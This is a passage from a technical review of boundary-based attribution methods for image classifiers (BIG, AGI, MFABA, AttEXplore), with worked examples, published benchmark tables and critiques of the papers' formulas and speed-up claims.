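Each AGI attack stops at the first point where the network predicts the attack's target class, but a much smaller change might also have flipped the prediction. In Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG), Wang, Fredrikson and Datta look for the smallest change by running several attacks on the image and keeping the adversarial example closest to it, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. They then apply ordinary Integrated Gradients along the straight line from that example to the image.

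### The normal vector as an explanation

Wang and colleagues regard the normal vector of the decision boundary, which is perpendicular to the boundary, as the only faithful explanation of a linear classifier. Moving in other directions can also raise the score, but part of that movement is parallel to the boundary and does not affect the decision. If the classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b, the normal vector is w, and the saliency map equals w for every image.

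In a ReLU network, each unit is either on or off for a given image. Images with the same on-off pattern form a region in which the network is linear, so the gradient is constant there. The decision boundary can change direction from one region to the next, so the gradient at an image may not be perpendicular to the nearest piece of the boundary.

For example, suppose a network with two pixels predicts "cat" when this score is positive:

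f(a, b) = 3a − 4 · ReLU(0.75 − b)

At the image (1, 1), the ReLU unit is off and the gradient is (3, 0), so the saliency map assigns b no importance. Darkening b below 0.75 turns the unit on, and the nearest boundary point is (0.52, 0.36), at a distance of 0.8. The gradient there is (3, 4), so b matters more than a. Extrapolating from the gradient at (1, 1) would instead put the boundary at a = 0, a distance of 1 away.

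Wang and colleagues' Proposition 1 limits how wrong the saliency map can be. Let g(x) be the saliency map at x, and suppose that for every point z within a distance δ of the image,

‖g(z) − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖z − x‖

The number λ limits how fast the map can change. If the nearest boundary point x′ is within δ, and n is the normal vector there, then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

The saliency map is close to the normal vector if the boundary is near and the gradient changes slowly. The proof takes one step, because n is the gradient at x′ and the assumption already covers x′. The result is therefore more useful the smaller λ is. In the example, the gradient jumps by 4 at b = 0.75, which is 0.25 from the image, so λ must be at least 16. With λ = 16, the proposition bounds the error by 12.8, while the actual error is 4.

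The proposition treats n as the gradient of the predicted class's score. This is correct for a network with a single score, but most image classifiers compute a logit for each class. The boundary between classes c and j is where their logits y_c and y_j are equal, so its normal vector is ∇y_c − ∇y_j. The published formula leaves out the second term. Using the predicted class's probability instead of its logit would largely solve the problem. When c and j share nearly all the probability at the boundary, the gradient of that probability is proportional to ∇y_c − ∇y_j, by Wang and Wang's formula from the previous section.

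### Two maps from the closest adversarial example

Wang and colleagues define two maps, both using the closest adversarial example x′. The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient of the predicted class's score at x′:

BSM(x) = ∂f_c(x′)/∂x′

BIG is Integrated Gradients of the same score, with x′ as the baseline.

BSM uses only one piece of the boundary, although the boundary of even a small network has many pieces near any image. BIG uses a line that may cross several regions, and weights each region's gradient by the length of the line inside that region. The table compares the maps for the two-pixel example.

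| Map | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 3 | 3 |
| BSM | 3 | 4 |
| BIG | 1.44 | 1.56 |

BIG's attributions add up to 3, the rise in the score from the boundary to the image.

The geometry also makes BIG's attributions mostly positive. The shortest line from an image to a flat piece of boundary meets it at a right angle, so x − x′ points in the same direction as n. If the gradient is constant along the line, each pixel's attribution is proportional to nᵢ², which can't be negative. This affects the localization scores below, one of which directly rewards positive attributions.

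### An approximate search

Finding the exact closest point on the boundary is equivalent to certifying local robustness, which means proving that no change below a given size alters the prediction. For piecewise-linear networks this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Ruling out all closer points is difficult because each additional ReLU unit can double the number of on-off patterns, and a piece of the boundary could lie in any of the corresponding regions.

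Wang and colleagues therefore settle for the closest point that three kinds of attack can find within a time budget. They run PGD with several limits on the distance from the image, from small to large. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that disappears once the class flips. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. If every attack fails, BIG starts from the last point that PGD reached, which isn't on a boundary.

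The next table gives the average distance to the point found as each attack was added. The success rate stayed the same throughout. The robust networks had been trained to resist attacks.

| ResNet50 network | PGD | + Carlini–Wagner | + AutoPGD | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 0.549 | 0.548 | 0.548 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet, robust | 2.870 | 2.617 | 2.617 | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.412 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 98.7% |
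| CIFAR-10, robust | 1.288 | 1.096 | 1.096 | 99.9% |

AutoPGD made no difference to the averages. The Carlini–Wagner attack helped a great deal on the standard CIFAR-10 network but hardly at all on the standard ImageNet network, where the average distance was 0.548. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that distance is a change of about a third of one brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single AGI step of 0.05 per pixel would move the image about 35 times as far.

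On the standard ImageNet network, the search found no adversarial example for more than a quarter of the images, probably because PGD searched only up to a distance of 1.1. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) attacked a standard ResNet-50 with seven PGD steps within a distance of 3, and its accuracy fell to 0.35%. A wider search would probably have found a boundary for nearly every image.

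### The cost of searching and the cost of integrating

The integration takes only 20 gradient evaluations, one for each point on the line. For the standard ImageNet network, the search used PGD at seven distances with up to 100 steps each, Carlini–Wagner with up to 100 steps, and two versions of AutoPGD with up to 100 steps each. If each attack runs once, the search takes at most 1,000 gradient evaluations, or up to 98% of the total. BSM skips only the integration, so it needs almost as much computation as BIG.

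In the 2022 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues also tested BIG with a simpler search, which uses only PGD and increases the permitted distance until an attack succeeds. On the standard network, all four localization scores were the same as with the full search. With the simpler search, an image whose class changes at the third distance needs at most 320 gradient evaluations, including those for the integration. AGI needs at most 450 with the 15 classes and 15 steps that Wang and colleagues gave it, or 800 with the settings in the previous section. They don't report running times. The caption to their table of search results mentions a time per image, but the table has no such column.

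### Localization on 1,500 images

The main test used 1,500 correctly classified images from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet, in which the box around the object covered less than 80% of the picture. Wang and colleagues compared eight methods on a standard ResNet50 and a robust one, using four measures:

- **Localization** is the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive attributions, divided by the area that the two cover together.
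- **Energy game** is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.
- **Positive percentage** is the positive attribution inside the box as a share of the total there, ignoring signs.
- **Concentration** is higher when the attribution inside the box lies close to its own centre.

Higher is better on all of them. Smoothed gradients are the SmoothGrad method from the previous section.

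| Network and measure | BIG | AGI | Smoothed gradients | Integrated Gradients | BSM | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, localization | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Standard, energy game | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Standard, positive percentage | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard, concentration | 4.35 | 4.01 | 4.06 | 3.97 | 3.88 | 3.92 |
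| Robust, localization | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Robust, energy game | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Robust, positive percentage | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Robust, concentration | 5.03 | 4.32 | 4.23 | 4.37 | 4.12 | 4.10 |

BIG scores best or ties for best on every measure except the energy game on the standard network, where smoothed gradients are ahead by 0.01. BSM is no better than the plain saliency map, so finding the boundary seems to help only when combined with integration.

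BIG's largest lead on the standard network is in positive percentage, but a map with no negative values would score a perfect 1 on this measure regardless of where it assigned credit. As shown above, BIG's shortest path makes most attributions positive, so a high score is expected. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the choice of starting point explains part of it. The squared gradient would have been a useful control, since it is never negative and takes one gradient evaluation, but it wasn't among the eight methods.

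The other leads are modest. If a box covers half the image, a map of random positive and negative values scores about 0.33 on localization and 0.50 on the energy game. The saliency map scores close to those values, at 0.33 and 0.47, and BIG is not far above them, at 0.38 and 0.54.

The 2022 version adds a fifth measure, the share of images in which the highlighted area and the box overlap by more than half. On this measure, smoothed gradients beat BIG on the standard network, but BIG was best on the robust one. Wang and colleagues object that smoothed gradients explain a smoothed copy of the network and may be less faithful to the original. The objection is reasonable, but it implies that a less faithful map can score higher on localization, which makes BIG's own localization scores weaker evidence of fidelity. Wang and colleagues report no insertion or deletion scores.

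The most direct evidence of BIG's fidelity comes from a photograph of a black dog and a white dog that the network labelled "Labrador retriever". Integrated Gradients with a black baseline attributed much of the label to the white dog, while BIG attributed most of it to the black dog. Removing the black dog changed the prediction to "English foxhound", but removing the white dog left it unchanged. BIG's attribution was correct for this photograph, and a test of this kind on a few hundred photographs would be more informative than the bounding boxes.

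### Straight and curved paths

AGI follows the attack's curved path because Pan and colleagues believe it is the shortest path through the network's learned features. Wang and colleagues reply that a PGD path can be twisted or even circular, and that a straight line works better. BIG with PGD alone beat AGI on all four measures on the standard network. But BIG also starts from one nearby point found by an untargeted attack, while AGI starts from many points found by targeted attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the path. Pan and colleagues isolated that effect in their own comparison but judged the maps by eye, so neither group scored both paths from the same starting points. MFABA's developers, whose method is covered in the next section, object to the straight line because they say its interpolated points add noise.

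Wang and colleagues also argue that AGI's curve violates symmetry, the axiom that two inputs with the same role and values should get equal credit. A curve can violate it, as *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows with the product function from the previous section, x₁x₂. On a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the credit for x₁ is the area under the path and the credit for x₂ is the area above it, so the curve x₂ = x₁² gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂.

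Wang and colleagues' own example, min(x, y) on the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), is less successful. They write that only the straight path gives both inputs a credit of 1, but the function rises by only 1 in total, so by completeness the two credits must add up to 1. The gradient also doesn't exist on that line, because x and y are equal there. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out the same problem for the maximum function in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. If a program computes the minimum as y − ReLU(y − x) and sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, as is usual, the straight path gives all the credit to y.

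The objection relies on Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, which Lerma and Lucas showed is false. For paths on which each input never reverses direction, symmetry requires only that the two symmetric inputs stay equal along the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which also uses a path that depends on the network, includes a proof that this condition is enough. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make the straight line unique again among such paths by adding the axiom that changing an input's units or zero point shouldn't change the attributions. Lerma and Lucas still think that abandoning straight lines needs a justification.

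AGI satisfies symmetry in the case that Wang and colleagues describe. If two pixels have the same value in the image and swapping them never changes any of the network's outputs, their gradients are equal. The first attack step therefore changes both pixels by the same amount, as does every later step, so they receive equal credit. Symmetry can fail only if swapping the two pixels can change the network's output for the target class.

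BIG satisfies the symmetry axiom but can still treat identical pixels unequally. Suppose a network predicts "cat" when min(a, b) is above 0.5, and the image is (0.7, 0.7). The points (0.5, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.5) are equally close to the image, and BIG has to use one of them as its baseline. If it uses (0.5, 0.7), pixel a gets all the credit. The axiom doesn't apply because the pixels have different values in the baseline, but it was meant to prevent this kind of result. Symmetry therefore gives little reason to prefer BIG to AGI.

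### Robust training as a substitute

Proposition 1 implies that searching for the boundary adds little if the gradient changes slowly. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, tends to produce such gradients. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between each ordinary map and its boundary-based version on a standard ResNet50 and on robust ones. The table shows results for robust networks trained against attacks up to distance 3 on ImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

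| Maps compared | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map and BSM | 8.48 | 0.41 | 59.96 | 1.23 |
| Integrated Gradients and AGI | 13.52 | 0.36 | 28.20 | 1.43 |
| Integrated Gradients and BIG | 17.07 | 0.69 | 31.22 | 2.73 |

The distances fall by a factor of 11 or more. Some of this drop may only reflect smaller gradients, because shrinking two maps also shrinks the distance between them, even if they disagree as much as before. A rank correlation would have avoided the problem.

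The first version of the paper concluded that on robust networks, standard methods such as Integrated Gradients give "effectively identical explanations" with much less computation. The 2022 version drops this sentence, and the localization scores don't support it. On the robust network, BIG scored 0.74 on the energy game and Integrated Gradients 0.65, a larger gap than on the standard network.

Even if the maps were identical, the computation would move from explanation to training. Integrated Gradients with 20 points uses up to 1,000 fewer gradient evaluations per image than BIG. As a rough example, seven attack steps for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, over 90 rounds of training, add about 800 million gradient evaluations. It would take about 800,000 explanations to save that many. Wang and colleagues avoided this extra training by downloading networks that were already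 trained.

The robust network is also usually less accurate than the standard one. Nourelahi and colleagues report an ImageNet accuracy of 76.15% for a standard ResNet-50 and 56.25% for a robust one. Because the two networks are different, a map of the robust network doesn't explain the standard network's decisions. The substitution therefore works only for someone willing to use the robust network itself.

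Nourelahi and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on 12 networks and found that robust training significantly improved the localization of gradient-based maps, including Integrated Gradients. Robust training made no significant difference to methods that use the network's internal activations or mask parts of the image. They also tested ResNet-50 networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images. One of these reached 77.31% accuracy, slightly above the standard network. The mixed networks' localization scores fell between those of the standard and robust networks. Mixed training may therefore be better for someone who wants clearer gradients without losing accuracy.

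Researchers haven't settled why robust networks have clearer maps. Wang and colleagues attribute it to smoother boundaries, but *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations* (2023) proposes that maps make more sense to people when they point along directions in which one natural image can change into another. Wang and colleagues also discuss a third explanation, that robust networks stop relying on patterns that tiny changes can disrupt. If so, a standard network's maps look noisy partly because the network uses such patterns, and removing the noise could make the maps less faithful.

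## MFABA: one untargeted attack with its gradients reused

Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) uses up to 98% of its gradient evaluations to search for a nearby adversarial example, then discards those gradients and computes 20 new ones along a straight line. More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution (MFABA; Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead builds the attribution map from the gradients computed during the attack. It runs one untargeted attack per image and stops at the first point where the predicted class changes.

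### The procedure

Let L be the loss for the predicted class, x₀ the image, and gⱼ the gradient of L at xⱼ, the point that the attack has reached after j steps. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point, starting with the image, and store it.
2. Take a small step that raises the loss.
3. Repeat until the predicted class changes or the attack has taken 50 steps.
4. Compute and store one more gradient, at the final point xₙ.
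5. For each pixel and each step, multiply the pixel's movement by the average of its gradients at the two ends of the step. The sum of these products is the pixel's credit.

As a formula, with j running from 0 to n − 1, the credit of pixel i is

MFABAᵢ(x) = Σⱼ ½ (gⱼ + gⱼ₊₁)ᵢ × (xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ)ᵢ

An attack usually takes 3 to 10 steps, so a map usually takes 4 to 11 gradient evaluations and never more than 51. On ImageNet, AGI takes up to 800 and BIG up to 1,020.

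Zhu and colleagues chose an untargeted attack because a target can misdirect the attack. If the image belongs to class A, and class B lies between A and C, an attack toward C is a poor way to find where A ends. *AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, adds that a targeted attack may cross several other classes on its way. AGI keeps assigning credit while the attack crosses them, after the network has stopped predicting the original class.

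Pan and colleagues had considered a very similar design for AGI and rejected it because one untargeted attack compares the predicted class with only one other class. *ABE* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software framework for attribution methods, makes the related criticism that MFABA's simple attack limits how much of the boundary it can explore. But Wang and Wang's formula implies that the gradient of the loss weights each wrong class by its share of the probability not assigned to the predicted class. An untargeted attack therefore tends to move toward the likely alternatives, whereas AGI's random draw of 20 ImageNet classes usually leaves out the closest one.

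### From the Taylor expansion to the trapezoid rule

Zhu and colleagues derive their formula from a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its slope and its curvature. Let Δⱼ = xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ be the movement in one step. Then

L(xⱼ₊₁) ≈ L(xⱼ) + gⱼ · Δⱼ + ½ Δⱼᵀ Hⱼ Δⱼ

Hⱼ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how each entry of the gradient changes with each pixel. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, it has more than 22 billion entries, so computing it in full at every step would be impractical.

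MFABA doesn't need it. The product HⱼΔⱼ is approximately the change in the gradient over the step, and the attack has already computed the gradient at both ends. Replacing HⱼΔⱼ with gⱼ₊₁ − gⱼ gives

L(xⱼ₊₁) − L(xⱼ) ≈ gⱼ · Δⱼ + ½ (gⱼ₊₁ − gⱼ) · Δⱼ = ½ (gⱼ + gⱼ₊₁) · Δⱼ

When we sum this over all steps, the intermediate losses cancel and the left side becomes L(xₙ) − L(x₀), the total rise in the loss. Splitting the right side by pixel gives the MFABA formula.

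The result is the trapezoid rule, a standard way to approximate an integral by multiplying the width of each strip by the average of its heights at the two ends. MFABA applies this rule along the path of an attack. *Integrated gradients*, a code example for the Keras programming library, averages neighbouring gradients in the same way for ordinary Integrated Gradients and labels the line "trapezoidal rule".

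For example, take L = a² + 2b and a path from (0, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1). The gradient is (2a, 2). A first-order sum uses only the gradient at the start of each step.

| Step | Gradient at start | Gradient at end | First-order credit to a and b | Trapezoid credit to a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 0 and 1 | 0.25 and 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 and 1 |
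| Total | | | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The true change in L is 3. The trapezoid sum is exact here because the gradient changes at a constant rate along the path. The first-order sum is 0.5 too low because it misses the growth in pixel a's gradient. An error like this can also change the ranking of the pixels. If L were a² + 0.75b, the first-order sum would credit a with 0.5 and b with 0.75, although the correct credits are 1 for a and 0.75 for b.

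AGI uses the first-order sum. It could switch to the trapezoid rule by computing one extra gradient per attack, since it already computes the gradient of the predicted class at all the other points.

Another option is the midpoint rule, which uses the gradient halfway through each step. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that it can reach second-order accuracy with as many gradients as the first-order sum. Second-order accuracy means that halving the step size cuts the error to about a quarter, as it also does with the trapezoid rule. But an attack doesn't compute gradients at the midpoints of its steps, so MFABA would have to compute them separately.

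Several later papers nevertheless criticise MFABA for the extra computation that higher-order derivatives require. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism, as do two papers whose first author also led the work on MFABA: *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) and *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The criticism is mistaken, because second derivatives appear only in the derivation of the method. The procedure itself computes only ordinary gradients, one per step and one at the end.

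Zhu and colleagues also take the derivation as proof of the sensitivity axiom, because the credits add up to a non-zero total whenever the loss changes. That property is closer to completeness, since sensitivity concerns an image and a baseline that differ in a single pixel, and an attack normally changes many pixels at once. Yavari and colleagues make this point about their own method, which also adds up gradients along an attack.

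### Sharp and smooth steps

MFABA has two variants, which differ in how they turn a gradient g into a step:

smooth(g) = sgn(g)

sharp(g) = g / ‖g‖₂

The smooth variant moves every pixel by the same amount, as in the signed-gradient attack. The sharp variant moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient and fixes only the total length of the step. If two pixels have gradients of 0.01 and 0.71, a smooth step moves both equally, while a sharp step moves the second 71 times as far.

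MFABA multiplies each pixel's movement by the gradient again to get its credit. If we count only the gradient at the image, the credit from the first step is proportional to |gᵢ| in the smooth variant and to gᵢ² in the sharp variant. The second pixel therefore gets 71 times as much credit as the first in the smooth variant and about 5,000 times as much in the sharp variant, which makes the sharp variant's heatmap more concentrated.

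Both rules rank the pixels in order of absolute gradient, as a saliency map does. Later steps can change the order, but a short attack has few of them. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, and Goodfellow and colleagues changed a prediction with a single signed step of 0.007. Some smooth attacks on standard networks may therefore end after one step, and MFABA's map would then use only two gradients. If the gradient keeps roughly the same direction throughout the attack, MFABA's ranking stays close to that of a saliency map.

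### Why MFABA uses softmax outputs

Zhu and colleagues attribute the network's softmax probabilities rather than its logits. In their three-class example, an attack changes the prediction from C to B. The first two rows of the table show their logits, and the last two show the corresponding probabilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before the attack | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Logit after the attack | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
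| Probability before the attack | 0.306 | 0.338 | 0.356 |
| Probability after the attack | 0.306 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

The logit of C rises by 0.05 although the network has stopped predicting C, so a map of that logit would show the attack as strengthening the evidence for C. The attack in effect swaps the logits of B and C and adds 0.1 to all three logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the added 0.1 doesn't affect the probabilities, and the probability of C falls as it should.

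*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* uses logits for the opposite reason, which is that they avoid saturation. When a network is almost certain, its probabilities and loss hardly respond to small changes in the image. In Wang and Wang's formula, the gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 − f_t, where f_t is the probability of the predicted class. Other things being equal, a step at a probability of 0.99 therefore counts a fiftieth as much as a step at 0.5. MFABA's map of a confident prediction mostly reflects the last steps before the boundary. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that the boundary explains the decision, but the map gives little weight to the evidence that made the network so confident.

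The published formula uses the loss, although Zhu and colleagues say they attribute probabilities. They treat the two as equivalent because the loss is −log f_t, so its gradient is the gradient of f_t multiplied by −1/f_t. At a single point, this multiplier affects only the sign and size of the gradient. But its magnitude grows as the attack lowers the probability. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the multiplier becomes 2.25 times as large. Late steps therefore count for more in a map of the loss than in a map of the probability, and the two maps can rank pixels differently.

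The published pseudocode puts a minus sign in front of the sum. This is correct for the probability, which falls during the attack, but it would reverse the sign of every value in a map of the loss.

### Path points that don't raise the loss

Zhu and colleagues' main objection to BIG is that its straight line between the image and an adversarial example may pass through points with a lower loss than the image, where the network is even more certain of the original class. They call a point aggressive if it lies within a permitted distance of the image and has a higher loss than the image. They argue that gradients at the non-aggressive points on the line distort the map and that MFABA should leave these points out.

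Their evidence is a set of heatmaps made with and without such points. The heatmaps without them look cleaner, but the comparison includes no insertion or deletion scores. The published pseudocode doesn't filter points out. Filtering may be unnecessary, because each attack step moves in a direction that raises the loss, so the loss should rarely fall below its starting value unless the steps are too large.

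Removing points from a straight path also has a drawback. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at the image, 0.3 halfway along the line and 1.5 at the adversarial example. The first half contributes −0.2 and the second half 1.2, which add up to the true change of 1.0. If we drop the first half because it leads to a non-aggressive point, the credits add up to 1.2 and the map is no longer complete. We could instead skip the middle point and treat the whole line as one step, but the trapezoid rule would be less accurate.

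The argument for fidelity is also doubtful. If changing some pixels makes the network more certain, a map faithful to the network should reflect that. A cleaner heatmap may simply be closer to what a person expects.

Zhu and colleagues also designed two straight-line versions of MFABA, which place the attack's points on the line between the image and the adversarial example. MFABA-norm places each point according to the share of the total distance that the attack has covered. If three steps have lengths 1, 1 and 2, their end points go a quarter of the way along the line, halfway and at the end. MFABA-cosine projects each point onto the line instead. The resulting maps resemble BIG's but look less noisy. Zhu and colleagues published only heatmaps for these versions, not scores that would compare straight and curved paths between the same two images.

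### The error rate

To show the benefit of the second-order term, Zhu and colleagues compared the error rates of MFABA and a "vanilla" version that uses the first-order sum.

| Dataset | Network | Vanilla | MFABA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 0.02058 | 0.01165 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.2613 | 0.01165 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.10221 | 0.04192 |

They define the error rate as

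| Σᵢ MFABAᵢ / (L(xₙ) − L(x₀)) |

The table's values can't come from this formula, because it gives 1, not 0, when the credits add up exactly to the change in the loss. In the example with L = a² + 2b, it gives 1 for the exact trapezoid sum and 0.83 for the first-order sum, so the worse method would have the lower "error". Zhu and colleagues probably subtracted 1 before taking the absolute value. That would give the usual check, which *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) describes as the relative error between the sum of the attributions and the true change in the output.

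On this reading of the table, the first-order sum misses the total by 26% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on CIFAR-100, while MFABA stays within the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. However, the table lists 0.01165 for two different networks on two different datasets, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows.

The error rate measures how accurately MFABA adds up gradients along its path, so a low error rate is not evidence of fidelity. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for Integrated Gradients, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the true change equals the error in the numerical integral. The same reasoning applies to each straight step of an attack. A path unrelated to the decision could therefore also have an error rate close to zero. The error rate can also understate inaccuracy,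 because attributing 0.1 too much to one pixel cancels out attributing 0.1 too little to another.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Zhu and colleagues tested both variants on three image networks: InceptionV3, ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older network with a simpler design.

| Network and measure | Saliency map | Integrated Gradients | BIG | AGI | MFABA, smooth | MFABA, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
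| InceptionV3, insertion | 0.2792 | 0.3215 | 0.4840 | 0.4629 | 0.5368 | 0.5407 |
| InceptionV3, deletion | 0.0445 | 0.0445 | 0.0557 | 0.0590 | 0.0640 | 0.0627 |
| ResNet-50, insertion | 0.1441 | 0.1467 | 0.2911 | 0.3695 | 0.3211 | 0.3237 |
| ResNet-50, deletion | 0.0387 | 0.0302 | 0.0485 | 0.0383 | 0.0574 | 0.0566 |
| VGG16, insertion | 0.1018 | 0.0973 | 0.2274 | 0.2910 | 0.2808 | 0.2856 |
| VGG16, deletion | 0.0297 | 0.0249 | 0.0390 | 0.0320 | 0.0424 | 0.0410 |

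The sharp variant's insertion score is 0.078 higher than AGI's on InceptionV3, 0.046 lower on ResNet-50 and almost the same on VGG16. Zhu and colleagues call this a reasonable trade for the increase in speed. MFABA has the worst deletion scores on all three networks. The sharp variant is slightly better than the smooth one throughout, by at most 0.005.

MFABA also scores best on all three networks for the accuracy information curve, which plots the network's accuracy against the amount of image information restored. Its lead over the next-best method is small, at 0.019 on InceptionV3, 0.003 on ResNet-50 and 0.011 on VGG16.

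The saliency map's score of 0.2792 on InceptionV3 is surprising, because Pan and colleagues had measured 0.537 for the same method and network. In 2024, while testing their later method, Local Attribution, Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images with the original scoring code. They added MaxViT-T, a newer network that combines convolution with attention. These are the insertion scores:

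| Network | Saliency map | AGI | MFABA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.533 | 0.572 | 0.538 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.315 | 0.501 | 0.320 |
| VGG16 | 0.270 | 0.397 | 0.279 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.490 | 0.645 | 0.441 |

MFABA's scores barely changed from the first test, but AGI's rose by more than 0.1 on each of the three original networks, and the saliency map's roughly doubled or more. AGI now beats MFABA on every network, including InceptionV3. (Under a corrected version of the metric, MFABA's score on InceptionV3 drops to 0.323.)

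MFABA does less well against the saliency map, leading by less than 0.01 on the first three networks and trailing by 0.049 on MaxViT-T. A second sample of 1,000 images gave much the same result, except that the saliency map was also slightly ahead on InceptionV3. We would expect this if short attacks mostly reproduce the saliency map's ranking. A saliency map needs one gradient evaluation, and the 3 to 10 more that MFABA typically uses seem to improve the insertion score very little.

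### Throughput and the advertised speed-ups

Zhu and colleagues measured throughput on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The table shows images per second, averaged over three runs, when each method processes as many images at once as it can. MFABA needs less memory per image, so larger batches also raise its figures.

| Dataset and network | MFABA | Integrated Gradients | BIG | AGI |
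|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 136.96 | 24.64 | 1.35 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 162.74 | 24.29 | 1.36 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 51.58 | 6.76 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 39.97 | 10.42 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The abstract advertises a speed-up of "over 101.5142 times" over state-of-the-art methods. This and the other speed-ups in the paper come from different rows and different rivals:

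| Advertised speed-up | Compared with | Dataset and network |
|---|---|---|
| 101.5142 times | BIG | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
| 139.2621 times | BIG | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
| 181.2463 times | AGI | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
| Over 1,000 times | AGI | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 |
| Nearly 8 times | Integrated Gradients | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
| Nearly 4 times | Integrated Gradients | ImageNet, EfficientNet |

The headline figure is cautious as a comparison with BIG, because it is the smallest of the four ratios between the two methods. But MFABA is only 3.8 to 7.6 times as fast as Integrated Gradients, the fastest of the three other methods in every row. These ratios depend on how many points Integrated Gradients used, which Zhu and colleagues don't state. With 20 points, the low end of the usual range, Integrated Gradients would need only about two to five times as many gradient evaluations as MFABA.

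The ImageNet speed-ups over AGI are plausible, since AGI's maximum of 800 gradient evaluations per image is 73 to 200 times MFABA's 4 to 11. The speed-up of over 1,000 times is harder to believe. With ResNet-50, the other three methods ran 2.7 to 3.7 times as fast on the small CIFAR-10 images as on ImageNet, but AGI slowed from about 3.5 seconds per image to about 7. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so AGI should need at most 360 gradient evaluations per image there, less than half its ImageNet maximum. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why it was slower.

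## AttEXplore: attacks built to transfer between networks

MFABA follows one short attack to the first point where the predicted class changes, and its maps score little better than a saliency map. AttEXplore, which several of the same researchers published in 2024, also assigns importance to pixels along an untargeted attack, but it computes each step from many altered copies of the image. Zhu and colleagues took this idea from attacks on networks that the attacker can't inspect.

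### Fooling an unseen network

Computing a network's gradient requires its weights. An attacker who doesn't have the target network's weights can attack a different network, called the surrogate, and hope that the resulting image also fools the target. An attack that often does so is called transferable. Ordinary attacks often fail to transfer. For example, in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a signed-gradient attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over into the next. On 1,000 images, it fooled the surrogate, InceptionV3, every time, but five other ImageNet networks only 41% to 51% of the time.

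Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, compare poor transfer between networks to overfitting. An attack fits an adversarial example's pixels to the surrogate, much as training fits a network's weights to the training data. The example may then fail on new networks because it exploits a quirk of the surrogate's decision boundary, just as an overfitted network performs poorly on new data.

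Attacking several networks at once would help, but training them is expensive. Lin and colleagues propose a substitute called model augmentation. Suppose T is a transformation of the image that hardly changes the network's loss. Then

f′(x) = f(T(x))

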